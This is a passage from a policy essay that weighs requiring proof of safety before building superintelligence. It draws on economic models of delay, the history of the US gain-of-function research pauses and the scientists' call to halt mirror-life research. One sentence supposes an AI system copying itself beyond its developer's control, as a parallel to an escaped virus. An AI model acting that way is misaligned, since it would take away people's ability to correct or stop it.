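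Building now has a positive average result, so a regulator who compared it only with never building would approve it. Waiting to find out is worth more than four times as much, because the builder avoids the loss of 80 and still collects most of the gain. But if the builder learns nothing by waiting, the only effect is to lose the first 1 of the gain.

The result depends on the loss being irreversible. If the builder could switch a bad system off after losing 5, building now would yield 1 + 9 − 0.5 = 9.5, which is better than waiting. Ball prefers this method of building, learning and correcting, and it is the better method wherever people can correct the mistake.

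Even if waiting might not reveal the answer, it is still the better choice as long as the chance that it will is above one in eight. A flawed test can be enough too. If a test catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, waiting for the test and following its result yields 6.5 on average. If the answer takes several periods to arrive and each period reduces the benefits by another 1, waiting is better for up to seven periods, equal at eight and worse after that.

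So option value can justify a halt, but only if people use the time to learn something or make the technology safer. A government that stopped frontier training and also let safety research decline would get the outcome in the bottom row of the table. Requiring proof of safety has an advantage over a plain ban because it gives developers a reason to look for evidence of safety, since finding it lets them proceed. People also dispute whether developers can find that evidence without building the system, and a rule that covered training could prevent the experiments that would settle the question.

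Governments also have to remain able to end a halt. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply the same thinking to governments and argue that anyone who believes transformative AI is possible should want radical efforts to keep regulatory options open.

### Adoption at a limited speed

Acemoglu and Lensman model waiting and learning across a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time, after 20 years on average. Some sectors that have already switched then cannot go back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

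Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually come. Under their learning rule, each year without one lowers that chance, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology once its yearly gain exceeds its expected loss, which is the current chance of a disaster, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the damage from being stuck.

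Their example assumes that half the sectors that switch will be stuck with the new technology and that damage runs from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and people discount the future at 4%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, their formula has no sector switching for roughly the first 18 years, and full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, switching should start after roughly nine years, but full adoption should take almost 60.

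A better technology should spread more slowly because damage grows with capability. A short delay also loses only a small part of the benefits when they will compound for a very long time.

The model supports caution, but it makes the generous assumption that bad news arrives at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, even if none has. That is reasonable for misuses that people can recognise from small-scale use, such as AI-written disinformation. It doesn't suit superintelligence, because 20 years without building one would not show whether anybody could control it. The model also assumes that society survives the disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

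The model also doesn't lead to a proof requirement for every system. Firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, so Acemoglu and Lensman propose sector-specific taxes or a "regulatory sandbox". Under the sandbox, sectors with little potential for harm can adopt freely, while the most dangerous uses are off limits until the risk looks low enough. This resembles Tegmark's graded classes, except that the restricted sectors open after enough time passes without a disaster, regardless of what evidence, if any, developers submit.

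*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that is either good or bad. People can learn which it is both by waiting and by using it more. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up, and it can never scale back. The firm is more willing to gamble than society is, because it gains disproportionately from success or does not bear all the harm, and it may know things that the regulator doesn't.

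They prove that a regulator who wants the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm might be learning, should cap how far the technology can grow in each period and revise the cap as information comes in. The right cap is the level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. A firm that privately gets bad news can go slower than the cap, and since the firm is biased towards risk, its decision to hold back is good for society too. They also prove that the regulator will have no reason to abandon such a cap later.

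This result challenges the proof requirement, because the regulator gets its guarantee without seeing the firm's evidence. But the regulator still needs its own estimate of the danger, and if that estimate is high enough, the best cap is zero, which is a halt. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. They thought the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal.

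Other economists recommend small trials. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) have the regulator choose between immediate release and a limited experiment, then use the experiment's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm. They found that taxes alone would not work, because developers and regulators hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator can't observe what a developer expects. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, concluded that liability after the event does better than restrictions beforehand in many situations, depending on how large the harm is compared with the benefits. Defenders of requiring proof answer, as Tegmark did to Ball, that liability fails when the harm exceeds anything the company could pay. For the same reason, a trial is useful only if it cannot cause the catastrophe.

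### How much extinction risk growth is worth

All these models leave open how large *B* could be. If AI could make everyone vastly richer, blocking it might mean giving up so much that even a serious risk is worth running. The economist Charles Jones examines this question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), using a model in which there is nothing to learn by waiting and the only choice is how long to run the AI. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and brings a constant yearly chance of extinction, which he sets at 1% and then at 2%. He describes both risk figures as completely made up.

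The rule he derives has the same ingredients as the break-even formula. People should keep running the AI as long as

*v* < *g* / *δ*

Here *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. At a risk of 1% a year, *g*/*δ* is 10, and the AI is worth starting. At 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, and people should shut the AI down at once. His figures put the dividing line at a risk of about 1.7% a year.

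How long to continue depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. For a risk of 1% a year, Jones's results vary enormously with this coefficient.

| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
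| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With a coefficient of 2 or more, even infinite consumption would improve life by only a limited amount, while extinction would still mean losing everything. Defenders of the proof requirement can use this to argue that *B* has a ceiling. But a coefficient of 1, which Jones uses as an example, is also a standard assumption, and someone who accepts it could rationally take a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

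Jones found one important exception. If AI also leads to medicine that extends life, the gains and losses are both measured in years of life, and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Large risks can then be worth taking even for people who are highly risk averse.

His simple model also leaves out what makes waiting valuable, because all the growth and risk happen at once and pausing cannot make the technology safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended it to allow for safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction, saying that a code error had affected the results on pausing and that, in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice for some parameter values.

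### The people who die during a delay

The most serious argument that delay also does irreversible harm rests on life extension. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced medicine might have saved many of those who die while a developer waits for approval. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The patient may die during surgery but will die without it.

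Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then lengthens the average life if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means that *p*, the chance of extinction, must be below about 97%. This is the same break-even formula with the stakes unequal in the opposite direction, because never building loses 1,360 years of life per person and a disaster loses 40. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

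Few people propose never building it, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait. Let *p₀* be the risk of a launch today and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let *m₀* and *m₁* be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*) ]

and people should launch at once if the formula gives zero or less. Suppose research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait is about eight months. Starting from 50%, it is about nine years. In both cases people launch with the risk at about 19%, because after that another year of research reduces it by less than the deaths during that year would justify. If research halved the risk every year, a 50% risk would call for a wait of nearly four years and a launch at about 3%. None of these figures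 is anywhere near the limits in the safety case literature, such as Clymer and colleagues' 0.1%.

According to Bostrom, the best delay is usually longer if people prefer benefits that come sooner, because distant centuries then count for less, or if they are averse to gambling with their lives. It is shorter if quality of life would be much better after launch. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time left, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. In most of his scenarios, the best delay is a few years at most.

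In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent" and counted the paper as an argument for it. Defenders of waiting can go further and dispute the paper's assumptions, because its conclusion depends heavily on several of them.

The largest assumption is that only people now alive count. Bostrom acknowledges this, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he writes that he had planned a second analysis giving weight to future generations, but set it aside and might never write it. In 2003 he had argued that, if future people count equally, even very long delays can be best so long as they reduce the risk of extinction. A delay is irreversible for the people who die during it, but their descendants can still have the technology, whereas extinction would leave nobody to benefit from it or correct the mistake.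 Anyone who gives future people much weight will therefore have a far larger *L* than Bostrom's 40 years.

The model also uses too high a death rate. Its constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of 8 billion people a year. The model therefore overstates deaths during a short delay by about three times. Using the lower rate raises the best wait in the 20% example from eight months to about eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. The argument from deaths during a delay still holds, but it no longer favours launching almost immediately.

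The calculation also assumes that only superintelligence could make lives much longer. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough from weaker AI or ordinary medicine would make waiting less harmful. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, launching superintelligence in 50 years might make sense, since most people could still expect to be alive then.

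Bostrom's preferred policy allows for something close to a safety case. He thinks developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause, because researchers would have the actual system to study. In one version of his model, the initial risk is unknown, anywhere from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Testing improves the average result even though the tests barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

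This is the option-value argument with the harm of waiting included. It gives some support for requiring evidence before deployment, but much less for requiring it before training, when a delay loses just as many lives and researchers learn less. Bostrom adds that the benefit depends on whether the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

He is wary of having governments impose the pause. He shares other critics' fears about careless rivals and sudden jumps in capability, and he also worries that work might move into military programmes and that a temporary halt could become permanent. When the launch date arrives, people may postpone it, then do the same at the next date. Even if everyone's preferences are consistent, those in power at any given time may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and so may their successors. The halt would then remove the option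 of launching later, which was the reason for halting.

Bostrom considers a rule that allows deployment only after a developer has met safety standards. He thinks it might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that regulators would find it hard to write sensible criteria precisely enough. Anyone who uses the break-even formula faces the same problem, since a regulator who knows what the risk threshold should be still has to decide what evidence would show that a system is below it.

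## Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a microbe so that it acquires a new ability or gets better at something it already does. Much of it is routine. The disputed experiments make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, so that scientists can learn which natural mutations to watch for and which vaccines to prepare. The altered microbe could infect a laboratory worker, or somebody could steal it, and it could then spread among people who have no immunity.

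Tegmark called attempts to build self-improving AI "digital gain-of-function research" and cited the biological kind as work that already faces binding rules. Scientists or officials have halted parts of the biological research three times since 2012. Between two of those halts, the United States tried a rule that let researchers proceed if they made a good enough case.

### The ferret experiments and the halt of 2012

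In 2011 two teams altered the bird flu virus H5N1, which people very rarely catch from one another, until it could travel through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam mutated the virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin fitted a mutated H5N1 surface protein to a virus from the 2009 flu pandemic. The work made headlines and prompted a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, as Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* recounts.

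The flu researchers imposed that moratorium on themselves. In January 2012 they announced a 60-day pause so that governments and scientific bodies could discuss the experiments, and a year later they declared it over in countries that had settled their rules. No official had required them to prove anything, and they chose when to end the pause. In February 2013 the US health department began putting H5N1 proposals of this kind through a special review.

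Anthony Fauci made the main defence of gain-of-function research. His institute supported such work and was part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. In 2012 he wrote that the benefits outweighed the risks because a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature than in a laboratory. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, replied that nobody had carried out a risk–benefit analysis before the experiments, and that virologists had never predicted a pandemic.

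Fauci's argument has the same form as Binder's comparison of the risk of launching AI with the background risk of waiting. Fauci's argument works only if the experiment reduces the danger of a natural pandemic by more than the danger it creates. Showing that natural pandemics are more likely than laboratory ones doesn't establish this, so Wain-Hobson was right to ask for the missing step. However, an experiment can help vaccine makers even if it doesn't predict which virus will cause the next pandemic.

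How bad an escape would be depends partly on how deadly bird flu is. By the World Health Organization's count, a little under half of the roughly 1,000 people with confirmed H5N1 infections since 2003 have died. That rate probably overstates the risk from infection, because people with mild illness often go untested. A strain adapted to spread between people might also be less deadly, and the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did not die. But a far milder virus could still be a disaster. COVID-19 killed millions of people, even though well under 2% of those infected died.

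### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, and staff at NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* cited the series of accidents as the reason to reconsider whether the riskiest experiments were worth it.

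On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air (U.S. government, 2014). SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The White House also asked researchers with existing or private funding to stop such experiments voluntarily.

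In November, the U.S. government (2014) published answers to common questions that show how narrow the pause was. NIH had identified 18 projects that might be affected, and asked the scientists in charge to assess whether the rule applied to their work. Work under contract stopped, while work under grants was subject only to a voluntary pause. Surveillance of flu in the wild continued, as did tests on natural strains, computer modelling, and experiments on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus. When the pause ended, press reports put the final number at 21 projects, of which NIH had exempted ten.

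A project could win an exemption only if the head of the funding agency found in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". An excellent safety record was not enough without an urgent need. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy for funding such work, regardless of what laboratories did in the meantime. So although the default had changed from funding the work to withholding the money, the government had taken on the job of determining whether the research was worthwhile.

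Opinion on the pause divided immediately. In Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called it "really excellent news", while many researchers were unsure how to proceed. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* raised the question of whether a moratorium struck the right balance between developing treatments and preventing altered pathogens from escaping.

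Later that year, in the journal *mBio*, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used data on past laboratory infections to estimate that one laboratory working for one year on a virulent, transmissible flu virus had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the possible death toll to get an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each laboratory-year. Fouchier replied in the same journal in 2015. He took into account the precautions in his own laboratory, including vaccinated staff and sealed cabinets, and estimated that it would cause less than one pandemic in 33 billion years.

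The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, a far wider gap than the one between Tegmark and Ball. Yet the specialists agreed about how the harm would happen and had records of real accidents. They disagreed mostly about whether general accident rates apply to an exceptionally careful laboratory, and a developer with good security would raise the same issue about AI.

NIH commissioned an outside firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. Its 2016 report, about 1,000 pages long, mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because its analysts thought the data on human error in laboratories were too poor to estimate the risk in absolute terms. Wain-Hobson complains that the report dealt mostly with biological risks and never weighed them against the claimed benefits. The government's biosecurity advisers used it to recommend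 extra oversight for a small subset of experiments.

The government had planned to finish the whole process in less than a year. It took three years and two months.

### Case-by-case review, 2017 to 2025

The funding pause ended on 19 December 2017 (Feedstuffs, *NIH lifts funding pause on gain-of-function research*). The health department replaced it with a review framework for proposals likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. NIH would refer such a proposal to a panel from across the department before deciding whether to fund it.

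The applicant now had to convince the panel that the science was sound, that the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic, and that the benefits justified the risks. The panel also asked whether the laboratory could do the work safely and respond to an accident, and whether a safer method would answer the same question equally well. The framework did not cover surveillance or the making of vaccines.

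Of the American rules on this research, the 2017 framework comes closest to requiring proof of safety. It withheld funding by default, but applicants could change that with evidence. It was not a ban, and it didn't require a guarantee or set a numerical limit like the one Wasil and colleagues proposed for AI. Only a handful of proposals reached the panel. In 2018 the panel cleared further work by both of the laboratories that had made the ferret viruses. The public learned of this from the press in early 2019.

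Critics objected that the panel met in secret and saw only what NIH staff chose to refer. They considered the review the relaxed rule that one of Akash's readers had feared. The review shows that researchers could meet the standard, but outsiders couldn't tell how demanding it was because the panel didn't publish its reasoning.

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy covering two categories of research: work with listed pathogens that could be misused, and work that could make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. A January 2025 NIH notice made researchers responsible for assessing whether their own work fell into either category. Their institutions needed a review committee and a designated contact. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump ordered its replacement the day before.

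### The ban and the review of 2026

Trump's executive order suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. In June 2025, according to a summary by the University of Maine, NIH ended support for such projects in countries of concern or countries with weak oversight and suspended all the others. NIH's notice defined the research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more pathogenic or more transmissible. As in 2014, the halt was to last until officials put a new policy in place.

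The U.S. government's replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was dated 20 July, more than ten months late, and creates two tiers with different rules.

The upper tier bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously damage society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, helping it to escape immunity, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first "explicit prohibition" on such work.

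The rules for the lower tier, "potential" dangerous research, are a proof requirement. The scientist in charge must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either tier. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution prepare a risk–benefit analysis and, if an agency wants to fund the work, a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. A single independent body for the whole government then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. It can also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered, and a scientist or institution that makes a false statement may lose federal funding for five years.

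The case applicants must make has also changed. In 2017 they could argue that a dangerous experiment was worthwhile and that their laboratory would contain it. In the terms Clymer and colleagues use for AI, that was a control argument. The 2026 policy requires something closer to an inability argument, that the experiment will not produce the dangerous result. The plan for reducing risk must aim to prevent that result, and applicants cannot use it as a way to carry out dangerous work safely. If a project unexpectedly seems to meet the definition, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

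On 28 July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects paused until agencies had issued guidance and set up the review body. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance and another gives 180, so the deadline was either 17 November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The list of regulatory changes in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, which includes NIH notices up to 16 November, still described the flagged research as paused and told institutions to watch for guidance. By then the suspension had lasted more than 18 months.

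### What the virologists object to

The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down broadly defined categories of research "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", in a statement quoted by CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-prevention director Shahbaz Salehi argued that ending the funding completely would undermine the country's "primary defense", since people can't prevent a threat they haven't studied.

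The government replies that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or countermeasures against bioterrorism. Research that could contribute to such products should have that benefit weighed against its risks. The policy also has not ended funding for all gain-of-function studies, as Salehi's remark suggests. But the government's reply applies better to vaccines than to the basic research used to decide which vaccines to make, and even lower-tier projects have had to wait during the suspension. The 2014 pause suggests that the loss need not be large if surveillance continues and officials grant exemptions. But that pause affected a couple of dozen projects at most, whereas the 2026 policy covers any biological agent that could produce one of the seven outcomes.

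That breadth is the second complaint. Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens. Under the new policy, research that carries a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome gets no money, while research that could potentially lead to one is reviewed. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), written by lawyers and published by Mondaq, calls the distinction critical because it determines whether a project is refused money or reviewed. The policy explains potential as what relevant experts would expect "with a non-trivial likelihood", and gives no number. Adapting a human virus to infect mice, a common step in testing drugs, changes which species it infects, but whether that counts also depends on a judgement about whether the result could seriously harm society. A scientist who faces a five-year exclusion for guessing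 wrongly may avoid borderline work.

Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, answers that no number of lists could cover everything biologists might try. He has a point, since the 2014 pause covered only three groups of viruses. A rule based on consequences covers new dangers and is harder to get around than a list, but it is also harder to obey because it leaves honest people unsure what it forbids. Ball and Tegmark had a similar argument about whether a law must define superintelligence.

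Brenna Doran, another infection-control specialist quoted by Infection Control Today, asked what gap the new committee would fill, given that safeguards already exist. The policy does address one weakness of the 2017 framework by sending every relevant statement from researchers to a central body instead of leaving referrals to staff at each agency. It also requires that body to publish its recommendations every year, though without sensitive details.

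### How far the comparison with AI goes

Tegmark's comparison overstates what American law does to virologists. The rules of 2014, 2017 and 2026 are conditions on federal funding. The law firm Jones Day (2026) pointed out in a November newsletter that, according to the policy itself, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require further legislation. A university that receives federal life-sciences funding must check all its research in that field and report dangerous work funded by others, but a company without federal funding is only encouraged to do so. Other federal rules do control who may hold certain listed pathogens, including in private laboratories.

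Funding conditions have a large effect in virology because governments pay for much of the research. Private investors pay for frontier AI, so an equivalent rule would have to be a statute forbidding companies to spend their own money on a training run, and the gain-of-function case provides no precedent for that.

Blocking the research also gave up less than blocking AI would. Researchers used enhanced viruses to answer scientific questions, and they could often get at the answers in other ways, such as by studying natural strains or parts of a virus that cannot reproduce. The U.S. government made the comparison with "potentially safer approaches" central to its review in 2014. AI companies, however, sell the greater ability itself. A smaller model may do for some safety experiments, but customers who want the more capable system have no substitute for it. In the break-even formula, *B*,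 the loss from wrongly blocking a safe activity, is therefore much larger for frontier AI, so the risk has to be higher, or the possible disaster worse, to justify the same rule.

Laboratories are also easier to control than software. A virus is kept in a known building, where inspectors can check the seals and count the vials. Anybody with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it somewhere else. The difference is smaller during training, when frontier developers need very large data centres. In biology too, information is harder to control than material. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the administration chose to have officials monitor the use of AI in biology instead of prohibiting funding for it. Under the policy, a scientist may design a dangerous agent on a computer,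 unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, but may not use federal money to make it. This is close to Ball's proposal to regulate the physical steps and not the models.

The halts give some support to the claim that temporary bans tend to last. One was supposed to take less than a year and took more than three. Another had a 120-day deadline for its replacement policy and was still in force after 18 months. Ending either one depended on officials finishing a document. A safety proof requirement lets a developer end its own halt, but only once somebody has written down what the developer must show and set up a body to judge it. On this record, a government that imposed the requirement before taking those steps could keep all developers waiting, however good their evidence.

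In one respect, the gain-of-function precedent supports Tegmark more strongly than he claimed. When the 2014 pause began, no gain-of-function experiment was known to have caused a pandemic, and the government was responding to accidents with other germs. Under U.S. government policy, a surge of patients that impaired the health system would count as "significant negative societal consequences", though it would be far less harmful than extinction. If the risk of that much harm can justify requiring researchers to show that their work is not dangerous, a credible risk of something much worse should justify at least as strict a requirement.

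The reason is the same in both fields. Once an altered virus is spreading between people, no laboratory can recall it, and an AI system that had copied itself beyond its developer's control would present the same problem. Recovery would differ, however. A pandemic eventually subsides as people gain immunity, and scientists can develop vaccines while it lasts. The deaths are permanent, but the survivors can change the rules. Tegmark's case for treating superintelligence more strictly than a virus depends on there being no such second chance.

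## Mirror life

Some biologists believe that mirror bacteria would leave no chance to correct a mistake. These are hypothetical cells made entirely of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had once hoped to create such cells, asked that nobody do so.

### How a mirror cell might spread

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, along with every other chiral molecule in the cell. An existing organism could not evolve into a mirror one, because all of these molecules would have to flip at once, so a mirror cell could come only from a laboratory.

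*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report, examines what might happen if a mirror cell escaped. The cell could not digest many ordinary nutrients, but common bacteria such as *E. coli* grow well on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions would too. Those nutrients are plentiful in many places, including inside animals, and engineers could also design the cell to use ordinary glucose.

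Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Immune cells normally cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which help to produce antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria constantly slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body usually clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Mirror bacteria also wouldn't need the special adaptations that limit many germs to a few species, so a single strain might infect people, livestock and crops.

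Outside the body, viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them, and most antibiotics produced by rival microbes might not work on them. Adamala and colleagues feared that mirror bacteria would spread like an invasive species, evolve, and repeatedly expose people, animals and plants to lethal infection. Mirror bacteria living in soil or water would not depend on infecting hosts, unlike a pandemic virus, which runs short of hosts as people become immune.

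Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could protect some patients and fields, but nobody could deliver them to whole ecosystems. The technical report also discussed releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria, but said this had "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms", in a passage Hanks quoted in The Debrief.

Adamala and colleagues hedged these conclusions. They could not "rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, and they thought that even a less versatile organism could do irreversible harm. They gave no probability. Michael Kay, one of the 38, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk. But the group did describe a step-by-step mechanism, with laboratory evidence for some of the steps, which is what Ball asked of people who fear superintelligence.

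### What the warning asks for

The group wrote that "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers", nobody should create mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures". This is almost exactly the irreversibility reply, in which the default is not to build and only evidence can change that.

The condition is easier to meet than some retellings suggest. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, described it as convincing evidence that the organisms are safe. The original condition is evidence that they are not extraordinarily dangerous, so showing that a mirror bacterium would be no worse than an ordinary germ might be enough.

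The clause about biocontainment makes the condition harder to meet, and The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* left it out when quoting the sentence. Scientists could make a mirror cell depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature. But evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and once the cell existed, somebody could fairly easily remove the dependence or repeat the method without it. A scientist therefore could not meet the condition by promising to contain the organism. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the group ruled out a control argument and allowed only an inability argument.

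The group recommended an interim ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and recommended that funders refuse to pay for it. They did not say who would judge the evidence, and they set no numerical limit on the risk.

They judged the capability to be at least a decade away. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that it might take 10 to 30 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reported an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars.

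The group's history makes the warning more persuasive. George Church, one of the 38, had earlier co-written *Regenesis* with Ed Regis. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the book proposed mirror life as a naturally contained system that would not interact with other organisms. In the warning, that isolation became a danger, because organisms that cannot recognise mirror life cannot stop it either. Kate Adamala, the article's first author, had been working towards a mirror cell, and most of the group initially doubted that the risk was serious.

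The scientists who warned against mirror life had reasons to reach the opposite conclusion, so their judgement carries more weight than a warning from people with nothing to lose. Even so, they were giving up a distant ambition, not a working product. The concern dates back to at least 1992, when a letter to *Science* told would-be makers of mirror life to consider its immunity to attack "in detail before getting started" (quoted in Smith's 2025 slides, *Opening remarks*).

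### Gathering evidence without building the cell

The condition would be impossible to meet safely if making a mirror bacterium were the only way to learn how it behaves. Ball raised the same difficulty about superintelligence. Biologists can partly avoid it because chemistry works the same way in mirror image, for all practical purposes, so only the mismatch between a cell and its surroundings matters. An ordinary bacterium living on mirror nutrients therefore faces the same problem as a mirror bacterium in the ordinary world, and researchers can grow the ordinary one safely. *Microbial Primer*, a review of the subject, proposes this experiment and also suggests testing which predators, rival microbes and immune responses depend on handedness.

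Some evidence of this kind exists, but it is mixed. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* supports one part of the warning, although weaker binding in a computer model doesn't show how a drug would perform in a patient. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* reports that the anthrax bacterium already has an outer coat of right-handed amino acids, and that a vaccine based on this material produced antibodies that helped immune cells engulf the bacteria. The immune system would therefore have some defence against mirror cells, but probably without the help of the T cells that strengthen most antibody responses. British science advisers cited by KZ24 noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

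Adamala and colleagues wanted much of the related research to continue. They recommended no new restrictions on making mirror proteins and nucleic acids for medicine or research, and said that most work on building ordinary cells from scratch should go on. They also suggested open, international studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and how to detect mirror bacteria. They would stop research shortly before the creation of a mirror bacterium, by preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They proposed considering ways to monitor purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA.

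### The dispute over how early to stop

The fullest dissent came from Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, in a comment in *Nature*. His laboratory took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment about 470 amino acids long. Since 2016 it has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, and it is still years from succeeding. A living mirror cell would need hundreds to thousands of components, correctly folded and assembled. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts taken from living ones.

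Zhu compared early restrictions to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. The comparison is weak because a faulty power line, unlike a mirror organism, cannot reproduce. His stronger argument was that if such distant possibilities justified moratoria, the same reasoning would call for restrictions across chemistry, physics and computer science. Supporters of the warning therefore need a way to choose which imagined dangers to act on. One reasonable test is whether the danger has a detailed mechanism and the research offers very small benefits.

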